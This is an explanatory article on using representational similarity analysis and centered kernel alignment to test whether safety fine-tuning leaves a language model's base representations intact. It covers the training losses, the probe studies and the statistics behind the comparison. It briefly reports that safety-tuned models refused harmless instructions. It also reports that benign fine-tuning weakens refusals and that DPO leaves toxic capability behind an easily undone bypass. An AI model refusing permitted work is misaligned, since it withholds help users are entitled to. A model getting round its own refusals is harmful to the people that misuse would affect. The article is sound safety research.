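# Representational similarity analysis as a test of whether safety fine-tuning leaves a base model's representations intact

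## Safety fine-tuning and what an intact base model would mean

Developers usually train a large language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the network's weights, typically billions of numbers, until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well across a very large body of text. The result is the base model. They then train the base model further to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. The safety part of this second stage is called safety fine-tuning, and it produces the tuned model.

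To find out how safety fine-tuning changed a network, researchers often run the same inputs through the base and fine-tuned models and compare their internal activations layer by layer. They commonly use representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists developed to compare how two systems represent the same things, or centered kernel alignment (CKA), a closely related method from machine learning. Both give a similarity score for each layer. If the score stays near its maximum through most of the network and drops only close to the output, it may seem to show that safety fine-tuning changed the top few layers and left the base model intact beneath them.

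### Layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture in terms that suit layer-by-layer comparison. The network first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Finally, the unembedding turns the final vector at each position into scores for the possible next tokens.

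The blocks do not replace the vector they receive. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. If $x^{\ell}$ is the stream at one token position before block $\ell$, and $a^{\ell}$ and $m^{\ell}$ are the outputs of that block's attention layer and MLP, then

$$x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}.$$

The residual stream vector at layer 20 still contains whatever layer 3 added, unless something in between cancelled it. A layer's representation of an input is this vector at a chosen token position. Its individual coordinates have no special meaning because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour.

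### What safety training does to the weights

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, list three common routes to a safer model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect malicious prompts $x$ with safe responses $y$ and adjust the weights $\theta$ to lower

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

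This is next-token prediction again, on a much smaller and more pointed set of texts; Mou and colleagues used about 4,000 examples.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs two responses to each prompt, a safe one $y_w$ and a harmful one $y_l$, plus a frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training lowers

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

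where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\tau$ a constant that controls how far the model may drift. The loss falls as the safe response gains on the harmful one, compared with where the starting model had them.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses and a scorer gives each a reward $r(x,y)$. Wu, Li and colleagues (*Sparsity Curse*, 2026) write the usual objective as the expected reward minus a penalty, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta_0})$, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model.

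No term in these formulas refers to a layer. Ordinary full fine-tuning can change any weight, and the terms in DPO and reinforcement learning that limit how far the model changes apply to its output probabilities, so nothing directly constrains the internal representations.

Measurements of the weights bear this out. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after training, counting DPO as a form of reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not visibly changed. After supervised fine-tuning the unchanged share was only 6–15%. That sounds like good news for an intact base model, but the changed weights lay in nearly every matrix of every layer, at similar rates. Wu and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning changed the layers between the embedding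 and the output head by roughly the same amount whatever their depth. (Supervised fine-tuning also changed the output head considerably.)

Rounding also partly explains why such a large share of the weights doesn't change. Models commonly store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) shows that this format rounds away any update smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. At full 32-bit precision, *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that only 0.54% of the weights stayed the same after an update in one reinforcement-learning run.

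The size of a weight change is also a poor guide to its effect on representations, which have to be measured directly. Mou and colleagues compared full supervised fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on to each matrix. LoRA moved the weights further than full fine-tuning in most layers, but it shifted the activations less on benign prompts and more on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

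### The claim under test

"Only the top layers changed" is worth testing as a claim about activations, meaning that safety fine-tuning changes the representations in the top few layers and leaves the rest as they were after pretraining. As a claim about weights, it is false for the models in these studies.

Minder and Dumas (2025), in *Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders*, give a reasonable argument for expecting fine-tuning to leave the base model largely intact. They note that fine-tuning takes little computation compared with pretraining and that there is little reason for it to disturb general knowledge and skills. They liken it to a pull request, a proposed set of edits, on a large code repository, but write that conclusive evidence was still lacking.

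Layer-wise profiles seem to supply some evidence that fine-tuning leaves much of a base model's representations intact. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports CKA between pretrained and fine-tuned versions of four models. The largest changes were in roughly the last tenth of the layers, where scores were around 0.7 to 0.9. That fine-tuning was for ordinary tasks such as machine translation, so the results bear on safety fine-tuning only by analogy. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compares activations in two fine-tuned versions of a robot-control model and concludes that fine-tuning "leaves early and middle layers intact".

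Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning preserves some representations more than others. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the direction in activation space that separates true from false statements was nearly the same in base and tuned models, while the direction that governs refusal was quite different. Yet base models can already refuse some harmful queries. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that three base models refused between 16% and 48% of a set of harmful queries, and that switching off a selected group of under 1% of their MLP neurons removed those refusals. Safety fine-tuning therefore acts partly on mechanisms formed in pretraining, which fits poorly with the picture of a separate layer on top of the base model.

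*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives a more careful formulation, the "shallow alignment hypothesis", which holds that some kinds of further training change refusal more readily than they change broader knowledge and reasoning. The survey finds evidence consistent with this hypothesis in selected models, but none establishing that core reasoning is always unchanged.

### Reassurance and warning

People run the check for two nearly opposite reasons. One is to make sure that safety training did no collateral damage. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the damage, the alignment tax, as

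$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}),$$

the drop in a general evaluation score $\Phi$ from the pretrained to the safety-trained model. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses the same subtraction for reasoning performance alone.

Safety fine-tuning can sharply lower a model's benchmark scores. When Mou and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on safety examples only, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 54.5 to 9.3. With LoRA, it fell only to 53.5. (The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so this damage comes on top of any from earlier training.) MMLU offers four options per question, so a model that had lost all its knowledge but still answered would score about 25. Mou and colleagues also found that the model often refused harmless instructions. It may have kept much of its knowledge but stopped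 giving it out, and a benchmark score can't distinguish that from losing the knowledge.

*The Alignment Veto* (2025) gives similar evidence. On sensitive questions about culture, models refused more often with safety training, but the average accuracy score of the answers they did give rose from about 0.48 for base models to 0.66 for fully tuned ones. The paper interprets this as "gating rather than erasure". The result is suggestive, but the same pattern would appear if models mainly refused the questions they would have got wrong.

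Yu and colleagues propose that safety training weakens other abilities because updates meant for refusal also change weights that serve those abilities. They tested this by training only the refusal neurons they had found. Llama-3-8B's score on grade-school maths problems then fell from 50.3 to 48.9, compared with 45.8 after ordinary LoRA. Training a random set of weights of the same size gave 49.1. Targeting the refusal neurons made the model safer than training the random set did, but the smaller loss in maths ability seems to come from changing fewer weights.

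The other reason for the check is concern that safety fine-tuning may leave harmful capabilities in place, which *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) sums up as "a shallow control on top of a deep model". *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) showed in a small model that DPO against toxic language left the toxic capability in place and taught the model to bypass it, and that the bypass was easy to undo. Several studies reviewed in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) also found that fine-tuning on benign data can weaken a model's refusals.

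A high similarity score seems reassuring about capabilities and worrying about misuse, but the two concerns depend on different conditions. Preserving capabilities requires the later layers to keep using the old representations properly. Misuse requires only that the harmful knowledge is still recoverable, since an attacker can retrain or manipulate the rest of the model.

### Three senses of "intact"

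A layer can be intact in at least three senses. Its geometry is intact if the distances between its responses to a set of inputs are the same as in the base model. Its information is intact if a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, can still recover the same properties of the input. Its function is intact if later layers still use the same features in the same way, with the same effect on the output.

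An experiment in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* distinguishes the information in a model's representations from its function. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, which already refused most harmful requests, on 10,000 reasoning examples with no harmful content. Unlike safety fine-tuning, this training weakened the models' refusals. The share of harmful requests they fulfilled roughly doubled, from 10% to 20% in the smaller model and from 13% to 25% in the larger.

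Zhu and colleagues then trained two probes at every layer. The probe that distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones still reached an accuracy of 0.98 after the fine-tuning. The other, which predicted whether the model itself would refuse, did no better at any layer than always guessing the more common outcome. Information about harm had survived, but its connection to refusal had weakened. The connection was probably not lost entirely, since both models still failed to fulfil roughly three-quarters or more of the harmful requests. They were still making some decision, even if a linear probe could not detect it. The effect did not appear in two runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model or in models from two other families.

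Fine-tuning can change how a model functions even when the model still uses mostly the same components. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined the attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) that carry a user's stated opinion into the answer. Seven of the ten strongest heads were the same in base and tuned Llama-3.1-8B, but their average effect more than doubled after tuning.

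RSA and CKA use only the pairwise distances or similarities between representations of stimuli, so any claim about information or function is an inference from geometry. If the distances matched perfectly, one set of vectors would be a rotated, mirrored or shifted copy of the other, and a newly trained linear probe could recover the same properties from both. Later layers might still fail to use the copy unless their weights had changed to match. Real scores fall short of perfect, so even inferring that both sets contain the same information requires separate evidence.

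### The steps of the check

A layer-wise comparison of a base model with its tuned version goes as follows.

1. Choose the stimuli. The choice can change the result a great deal: at layer 23 of the smaller model in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the CKA distance between the versions before and after training was 2.27 times as large on harmful prompts as on harmless ones.
2. Run every stimulus through both models and record the activations at each layer, at a fixed token position (often the last) or at all of them.
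3. For each model and layer, compute how similar or distant the responses are for every pair of stimuli. With $n$ stimuli this gives an $n \times n$ table.
4. Compare the base model's table with the tuned model's table at the same layer, which reduces the two to a single score.
5. Plot the scores against depth to get the layer-wise profile.
6. Interpret the profile, that is, move from "the scores are high up to layer 28" to a statement about what safety fine-tuning did to the model.

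## How representational similarity analysis compares two systems

### Responses that do not line up

Neuroscientists developed RSA to compare systems whose responses they could not match element by element. Suppose a researcher shows the same pictures to a computer model of vision and to a person in a brain scanner. The model's response to a picture is a list of activations, one per unit. The brain's response is a list of signal strengths, one per voxel, a small block of tissue containing many neurons. The two lists usually differ in length, and no voxel has a known counterpart among the model's units. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) describe this correspondence problem in *Representational similarity analysis*. It also arises between measuring techniques, between individuals and between species.

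One way to compare two systems is to fit a mapping from one system's units to the other's. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) point out in *Representational geometry* that this can be difficult and generally requires a separate set of recordings. RSA needs no mapping because it compares responses only within each system. For each pair of stimuli, it measures the distance between the system's two responses and enters it in a table, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), whose rows and columns are the stimuli. Two systems that received the same stimuli therefore have tables of the same shape, however many neurons, voxels or units each system has, and a researcher can compare the tables directly.

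The idea behind representational similarity analysis predates the name. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that relations among mental representations mirror relations among the things represented. In 1998 Shimon Edelman and colleagues applied similarity analysis to functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) responses to pictures of animals and vehicles. In 2000 Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell used distances between activations to compare artificial neural networks.

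Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) made the method widely known with *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, which compared how two monkeys and four people responded to the same 92 pictures of objects. The monkey data were recordings from 674 single neurons in inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, and the human data were fMRI measurements of 316 voxels in the same region of each person's brain. They note that neurons can't be matched one to one even within a species, because individuals have different numbers of them. Yet the two tables, with 4,186 distances each, looked very similar. In both species, the responses to animate and inanimate objects formed separate clusters, with faces and bodies grouped among the animate ones, and the finer distances within categories matched too.

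They also scored each picture separately, by correlating its distances to the other 91 pictures in one species with the same distances in the other. The correlation was significant for about two-thirds of the pictures. The two worst matches were an aubergine and the back of a human head, the only two pictures that the human participants had described as ambiguous.

### From responses to a score

The calculation starts with one response vector per stimulus, which for a language model is a residual stream vector. The researcher then chooses a distance measure, and every such measure discards some information about the vectors.

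The original papers favoured the correlation distance,

$$d_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = 1 - \frac{(x-\bar{x})\cdot(y-\bar{y})}{\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert\,\lVert y-\bar{y}\rVert},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the coordinates of $x$, subtracted from each of them. It is 0 for two responses with the same pattern of highs and lows, 1 for unrelated patterns and 2 for exact opposites. Cosine distance is the same formula without the subtraction. Euclidean distance, $\lVert x-y\rVert$, is ordinary straight-line distance.

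Correlation distance depends on neither the strength of a response nor its average level, cosine distance depends on the average level but not the strength, and Euclidean distance depends on both. For example, doubling the response (1, 2, 3) gives (2, 4, 6), which has correlation and cosine distances of 0 from the original but a Euclidean distance of 3.7. Adding 10 to each coordinate of the original gives (11, 12, 13), which has a correlation distance of 0 from the original, a cosine distance of about 0.05 and a Euclidean distance of 17.3.

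Ignoring the average level makes sense in brain imaging because researchers already study a region's overall activation separately. Kriegeskorte and Kievit note that correlation distance complements that analysis. Ignoring the average is harder to justify in a language model, where the coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, so their average is just the vector's position along one arbitrary direction. Some transformers subtract this average from each block's input, so it has no effect on later computation, but others, including the Llama models, only rescale the vector.

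Noise complicates the choice further. Random error pushes two recorded responses apart more often than it pushes them together, so two identical responses appear to lie some distance apart. Cross-validated distances remove this bias by using two independent recordings of each stimulus. The squared Euclidean version is

$$\hat{d}^{\,2}(x,y) = (x_1-y_1)\cdot(x_2-y_2),$$

where the subscripts mark the first and second recordings. Errors in the two recordings are unrelated, so they cancel on average. The estimate can come out negative when the true distance is close to zero, which is why the field speaks of "dissimilarities" rather than distances.

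Every version of the table discards which units produced the distances. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, explain that the same distances can arise whether a few neurons carry a piece of information or the whole population shares it. The distances still capture more than which information a probe could read. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe an fMRI study in which researchers could decode the colour a person was seeing, with the highest accuracy in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. However, the distances between colours matched human perception in a later area, V4, and not in V1.

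The last step compares the tables. A table for $n$ stimuli is symmetric, with zeros on the diagonal, so the researcher keeps only the $n(n-1)/2$ entries above the diagonal and correlates them with the same entries from the other system:

$$\text{score} = \operatorname{corr}\!\left(\{d^{\text{base}}_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{d^{\text{tuned}}_{ij}\}_{i<j}\right).$$

Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line relates the two lists of distances. Adding a constant to every distance in one system, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change it. Spearman correlation uses the distances' ranks instead of their values, so it stays the same under any change that keeps the distances in the same order.

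Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend rank correlations because fMRI may distort the underlying distances in ways nobody can model confidently. (They prefer a different one, Kendall's $\tau_A$, when a theory predicts that many distances are exactly equal, since Spearman tends to favour such theories over more detailed and more accurate ones.)

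### A worked example with four prompts

Suppose A and B are ordinary prompts, C and D are harmful ones, and the Euclidean distances between the responses at some layer are as follows.

| Pair | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (both ordinary) | 2 | 2 |
| A and C | 4 | 8 |
| A and D | 5 | 8.5 |
| B and C | 4 | 8 |
| B and D | 5 | 8.5 |
| C and D (both harmful) | 3 | 1 |

Safety fine-tuning moved the harmful prompts about twice as far from the ordinary ones and drew them close to one another. The average distance between the two groups rose from 1.8 times the average distance within them in the base model to 5.5 times in the tuned model. One would expect this kind of change if the model had learned to treat harmful prompts as a single class.

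The base distances average 3.83 and the tuned distances 6. Subtracting these averages, multiplying the results pair by pair and adding them up gives 18. The squared deviations sum to 6.83 for the base model and 61.5 for the tuned one, so the Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{18}{\sqrt{6.83 \times 61.5}} \approx 0.88.$$

Spearman is higher still, at 0.94, because the only change in the order is that A–B and C–D have swapped places at the bottom.

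Both scores are high because the base model already placed the harmful prompts further from the ordinary ones than the two prompts in either pair were from each other. Fine-tuning exaggerated that arrangement, and a correlation depends mostly on whether the same distances are still large relative to the others. If fine-tuning had exactly doubled the four distances between the groups and left the two within them unchanged, Pearson would be 0.97 and Spearman would be 1.

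Scoring the prompts one at a time, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues did with their pictures, does not help here. C's distances to A, B and D go from 4, 4 and 3 to 8, 8 and 1. The old and new distances correlate perfectly, and the same is true for D. A perfect correlation is almost unavoidable with only three distances, two of them equal, but the two prompts that moved still get perfect scores.

Small choices in the procedure also affect the score. Some researchers use cosine similarity instead of a correlation, which gives 0.96 for the two lists of six distances. Correlating the full tables, including the zeros on the diagonal, raises Pearson from 0.88 to 0.91, because every stimulus is at distance zero from itself in any system. All of these figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "similarity 0.96" would not guess that the separation between harmful and ordinary prompts had tripled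 relative to the spread within each group.

### How neuroscientists judge a score

Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model of the brain would not score 1 against them. Neuroscientists therefore estimate a noise ceiling, which Nili and colleagues define as the expected score of the unknown true model, given the noise in the data.

Researchers estimate an upper and a lower bound for the noise ceiling. For the upper bound, they average all the subjects' distance tables (after rescaling or ranking the distances, depending on the correlation) and correlate the average with each subject's table. This estimate is too high because the average includes each subject's noise. For the lower bound, they correlate each subject's table with the average of the other subjects' tables. This estimate is too low because an average over a limited number of people only approximates the true distances.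 A model that falls short of the ceiling leaves something unexplained. If a model reaches a ceiling far below 1, researchers need better data to find any remaining faults in it.

Researchers also have to check whether a score could have arisen by chance. The usual test shuffles the stimulus labels of one table many times and counts how often a shuffled table scores as well as the real one. This test needs a reasonable number of stimuli, and the toolbox that Nili and colleagues released requires at least 20. The four prompts in the example are too few, because there are only 24 ways to relabel them and 6 of those give a Pearson correlation of 0.88 or more. Swapping the harmful pair with the ordinary pair in the tuned model even raises the score to 0.90.

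The choice of stimuli adds further uncertainty, because researchers usually want to draw conclusions about pictures in general, not only the 92 they showed. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) simulated what happens when a test ignores this uncertainty. They built pairs of models that performed equally well over 1,000 stimuli, ran simulated experiments on small samples of those stimuli, and tested whether one model beat the other. A sound test would produce false positives at most 5% of the time. Tests that allowed for variation between subjects but not between stimuli produced them up to 60% of the time. Adding subjects made these tests worse, because it reduced the estimated error without removing the chance differences caused by the choice of stimuli.

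The remedy is to resample the stimuli as well. In a bootstrap, the researcher repeatedly draws a new set of the same size from the original stimuli, with some repeated and others missing, and recalculates the score each time. The spread of these scores estimates how much the score would vary with new stimuli. When a stimulus appears twice in a sample, Schütt and colleagues leave out the distance between the two copies, because it would be zero in both tables.

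Resampling subjects and stimuli together turned out to overstate the uncertainty. Schütt and colleagues showed that the simple version counts the measurement noise three times, and they corrected it by combining three bootstraps:

$$\hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{corrected}} = 2\left(\hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{subj}} + \hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{stim}}\right) - \hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{both}}.$$

The first two terms come from resampling only the subjects and only the stimuli, and each contains the noise once. Doubling their sum gives four copies of the noise, and subtracting the joint bootstrap removes three, leaving one. They checked the method on simulated brain data generated from an image-recognition network, where they knew the right answer, and released it in the Python package rsatoolbox.

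The package also includes measures for comparing tables that, unlike ordinary correlations, account for dependence between the distances. All distances involving a given stimulus use the same recording of it, so an error in that recording affects them all. One of these measures is mathematically equivalent to linear CKA when the noise is independent and equally large for every stimulus.

### What carries over to a language model

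Many of these techniques deal with measurement noise, and a language model's activations have almost none. Running the same prompt twice through the same weights gives the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. Cross-validated distances are therefore unnecessary, because with two identical recordings the formula reduces to ordinary squared Euclidean distance. The main argument for rank correlations also weakens, since researchers can read the activations directly instead of through a scanner, and Spearman correlation discards information about how far the prompts' representations moved.

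The noise ceiling for a deterministic network is 1, so any score below 1 reflects a real difference between the two models on those prompts. In neuroscience, noise lowers the ceiling and gives researchers a useful reference point. They can tell, for example, that a model scoring 0.5 against a ceiling of 0.55 is doing nearly as well as the data allow. Without that reference point, a score of 0.95 between a base and a tuned model shows only that something changed, and researchers need some other comparison to judge whether 0.95 is high or low.

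Distances between brain responses also get much of their meaning from noise. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen show that the geometry determines all the information the responses carry about the stimuli, provided that the noise has a known distribution and is equally strong in every direction and for every stimulus. Two stimuli are then hard to tell apart if the distance between their responses is small compared with the noise. In a network without noise, a later layer could in principle amplify even a tiny difference, so how much a distance matters depends on the weights applied to the responses, which the table of distances does not include.

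The label-shuffling test still works but is of little use here, because it tests whether two tables are unrelated. A tuned model starts out as an exact copy of its base model, so with a few hundred prompts, the test would find a relationship between almost any tuned model and its base.

Resampling the stimuli carries over in full and may be the most useful technique to borrow, since prompts are a sample just as pictures are. With one base model and one tuned model, there are no subjects to resample and no noise to correct for, so an ordinary bootstrap over prompts is enough. It can put error bars on each layer's score and, if every layer uses the same resampled prompts, on the difference between layers. A drop in the score near the output is hard to interpret if it appears for some samples of prompts but not others. The bootstrap can't account for kinds of prompt missing from the original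 set.

The nearest counterpart to a group of subjects would be several models tuned from the same base model with different random seeds or training data. A profile from a single tuned model describes only that model, and testing it on more prompts cannot establish whether another training run would give the same result.

The biggest difference from comparing a monkey with a human is that the coordinates of a base model and its tuned version already correspond. The two models have the same architecture, and the tuned weights began as the base weights, so coordinate 512 of the residual stream at layer 20 in one has an obvious counterpart in the other. A researcher can therefore subtract one vector from the other. RSA discards that correspondence, so a rotated copy that later layers could not use would still score a perfect 1. RSA is still useful for questions about relations between prompts,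 but it is optional for these two models, whereas it was close to necessary for the monkey and the human.

### Early use on language models

Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox meets blackbox*, were among the first to apply RSA to language models. They used a chapter of a Harry Potter novel to compare several models, including BERT, an early transformer, and two recurrent networks, ELMo and GoogleLM, which process text one word at a time. They used cosine similarity to compare representations within each model, then Pearson correlation to compare the resulting tables between models.

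They also compared each model with itself while changing only the number of preceding sentences it received, and called this representational stability analysis. In the recurrent networks, the first layer's representations stopped changing once the context exceeded three sentences. BERT's kept changing as the context grew, and its first layer was more sensitive to context than its last. BERT's first and last layers had a similarity of only about 0.35, compared with 0.75 to 0.80 for the two layers of each recurrent network, though BERT has ten layers between its first and last.

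Abnar and colleagues then compared the models with fMRI recordings of eight people reading the same chapter. The people's tables agreed with one another at only about 0.55 on average, and the models scored low against all of them. The models most similar to the brain recordings were not the best at language tasks. Abnar and colleagues were wary of reading much into such scores, and wrote that "merely demonstrating a correlation between two black boxes is clearly not sufficient".

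The check on a safety-tuned model has the same design as their stability analysis, except that it varies training instead of context. Other researchers soon used RSA this way to compare BERT before and after fine-tuning.

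## How centered kernel alignment is computed

RSA requires the researcher to choose a distance and a way of comparing the tables, and in the four-prompt example the score ranged from 0.88 to 0.96 depending on those choices. The usual, linear form of CKA specifies both. CKA comes from research on kernel methods, a family of learning algorithms that work only with the similarities between data points. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for comparing neural networks.

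### From activations to a score

Let $X$ be the $n \times p$ matrix of the base model's activations at one layer, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each of the layer's coordinates. Let $Y$ be the matrix of the tuned model's activations for the same stimuli in the same order.

1. Centre the columns, by subtracting from each coordinate its average over the stimuli. (Correlation distance centres each response over its own coordinates instead.)
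2. Compute $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. Entry $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of the base model's centred responses to stimuli $i$ and $j$, which is large and positive when both lie far from the average in the same direction.
3. Take the cosine between the two $n \times n$ tables, treating each as one long list of numbers:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KL)}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F}.$$

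The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 when one table is a multiple of the other, and it is never below 0.

Centring matters because scores from an earlier, uncentred version of the measure can be misleading. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) gives an example with two classes of points, one at $(-1,0)$ and the other at $(1,0)$. It measures the similarity of two points by their dot product plus 1, and compares the resulting table with a table of which points share a label. Position fully determines the label, so the two tables should agree perfectly. When the classes are the same size, the score is 0.71 without centring and 1 with it. The paper also tests how well each score tracks the accuracy of classifiers built on different similarity measures.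 On one of its five datasets, the correlation was 0.95 with centring and −0.45 without.

Without centering, the score for a language model is more likely to be too high than too low. If the activations at a layer share a large offset in each model, the uncentered dot products within each model are nearly equal for every pair of prompts. The score then approaches 1 regardless of how fine-tuning changed the differences between prompts.

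### A cheaper form

Rearranging the matrix products gives the same score from a different pair of tables:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

Each entry of $Y^\top X$ is, up to a constant factor, the covariance across stimuli between one coordinate of the tuned model and one of the base model. The numerator is the sum of the squares of these entries, so CKA can't be negative, and it is 0 only if every coordinate in one model is uncorrelated with every coordinate in the other.

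The tables in this form are $p \times p$ instead of $n \times n$, which requires much less computation when there are many more stimuli than coordinates. In one experiment, Kornblith and colleagues used 75,804 tokens as stimuli. A table of all pairs would have 5.7 billion entries, whereas $X^\top X$ for a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates has about 17 million, regardless of the number of tokens. With a few hundred prompts, the original form requires less computation.

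### Other kernels

A kernel is a rule for scoring the similarity of two vectors, and the dot product is only the simplest. The general version of CKA uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Arthur Gretton and colleagues devised in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are statistically independent. For any two kernel tables $K$ and $L$,

$$\text{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}, \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

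where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Multiplying a table by $H$ on both sides centres its rows and columns. HSIC grows with the size of the activations, so CKA divides it by $\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}$. With dot products this is linear CKA again.

The main alternative to the linear kernel is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $k(x,x') = \exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$. It equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a small bandwidth $\sigma$ makes the score depend mostly on which stimuli are close neighbours, and that the standard HSIC estimate inflates scores in small samples. Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between stimuli. They found that RBF and linear kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and used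 linear CKA by default.

### What a similarity score should ignore

Kornblith and colleagues chose CKA because of the kinds of changes that don't affect it. The numbering of a network's units is arbitrary, so any score for comparing separately trained networks has to be unaffected by some differences, but researchers disagreed about how many.

Maithra Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that a similarity measure should ignore every invertible linear map, meaning any mixing and stretching of the coordinates that can be undone. If a layer's activations change from $X$ to $XA$ and the next layer's weights change from $W$ to $A^{-1}W$, the product is still $XW$ and the network's output is the same. They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which ignores such maps. CCA finds a weighted sum of the coordinates in each model so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the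 stimuli. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The similarity score is the average of the correlations, or of their squares.

Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a score becomes meaningless once a layer has at least as many units as there are stimuli. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are both $n \times p$ matrices with $p \ge n$, and that the $n$ rows of each are linearly independent, as they almost always are in practice. One can then add $p-n$ further rows to each matrix to make it square and invertible. Call the results $X'$ and $Y'$, with the added rows chosen at right angles to the originals. The matrix $A = X'^{-1}Y'$ is invertible, and $XA = Y$. A score $s$ that ignores invertible linear maps must therefore satisfy

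$$s(X,Z) = s(XA,Z) = s(Y,Z)$$

for any third representation $Z$. Put $X$ itself in place of $Z$, and $Y$ turns out to be exactly as similar to $X$ as $X$ is to itself. That holds even if $Y$ is random noise.

This is a practical problem for language models, because a layer-wise comparison with 500 prompts and 4,096 coordinates would give a CCA score of 1 at essentially every layer, for any two models. Adding stimuli reduces the problem only slowly. With 8,192 stimuli, two unrelated random representations of that width would still have a mean squared canonical correlation of about one half, because each spans half of the available dimensions.

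Their other objection is that stretching activations changes what a network learns from them, because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Networks trained from different random starting weights also end up with similar large principal components, which suggests that the relative size of the components is a real feature of what the networks learned.

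Kornblith and colleagues therefore want a score that stays the same only under rotations (including reflections and reorderings of the units) and uniform scaling, which multiplies all the activations by one number. Neither changes the relative distances between stimuli. A score that also stayed the same when individual coordinates were rescaled would stay the same under every invertible linear map, because any such map is a rotation, then a separate rescaling of each coordinate, then another rotation.

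"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested similarity measures on ten image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, the test checked whether the most similar layer of another was the one at the same depth. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, and between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time with canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and its variants.

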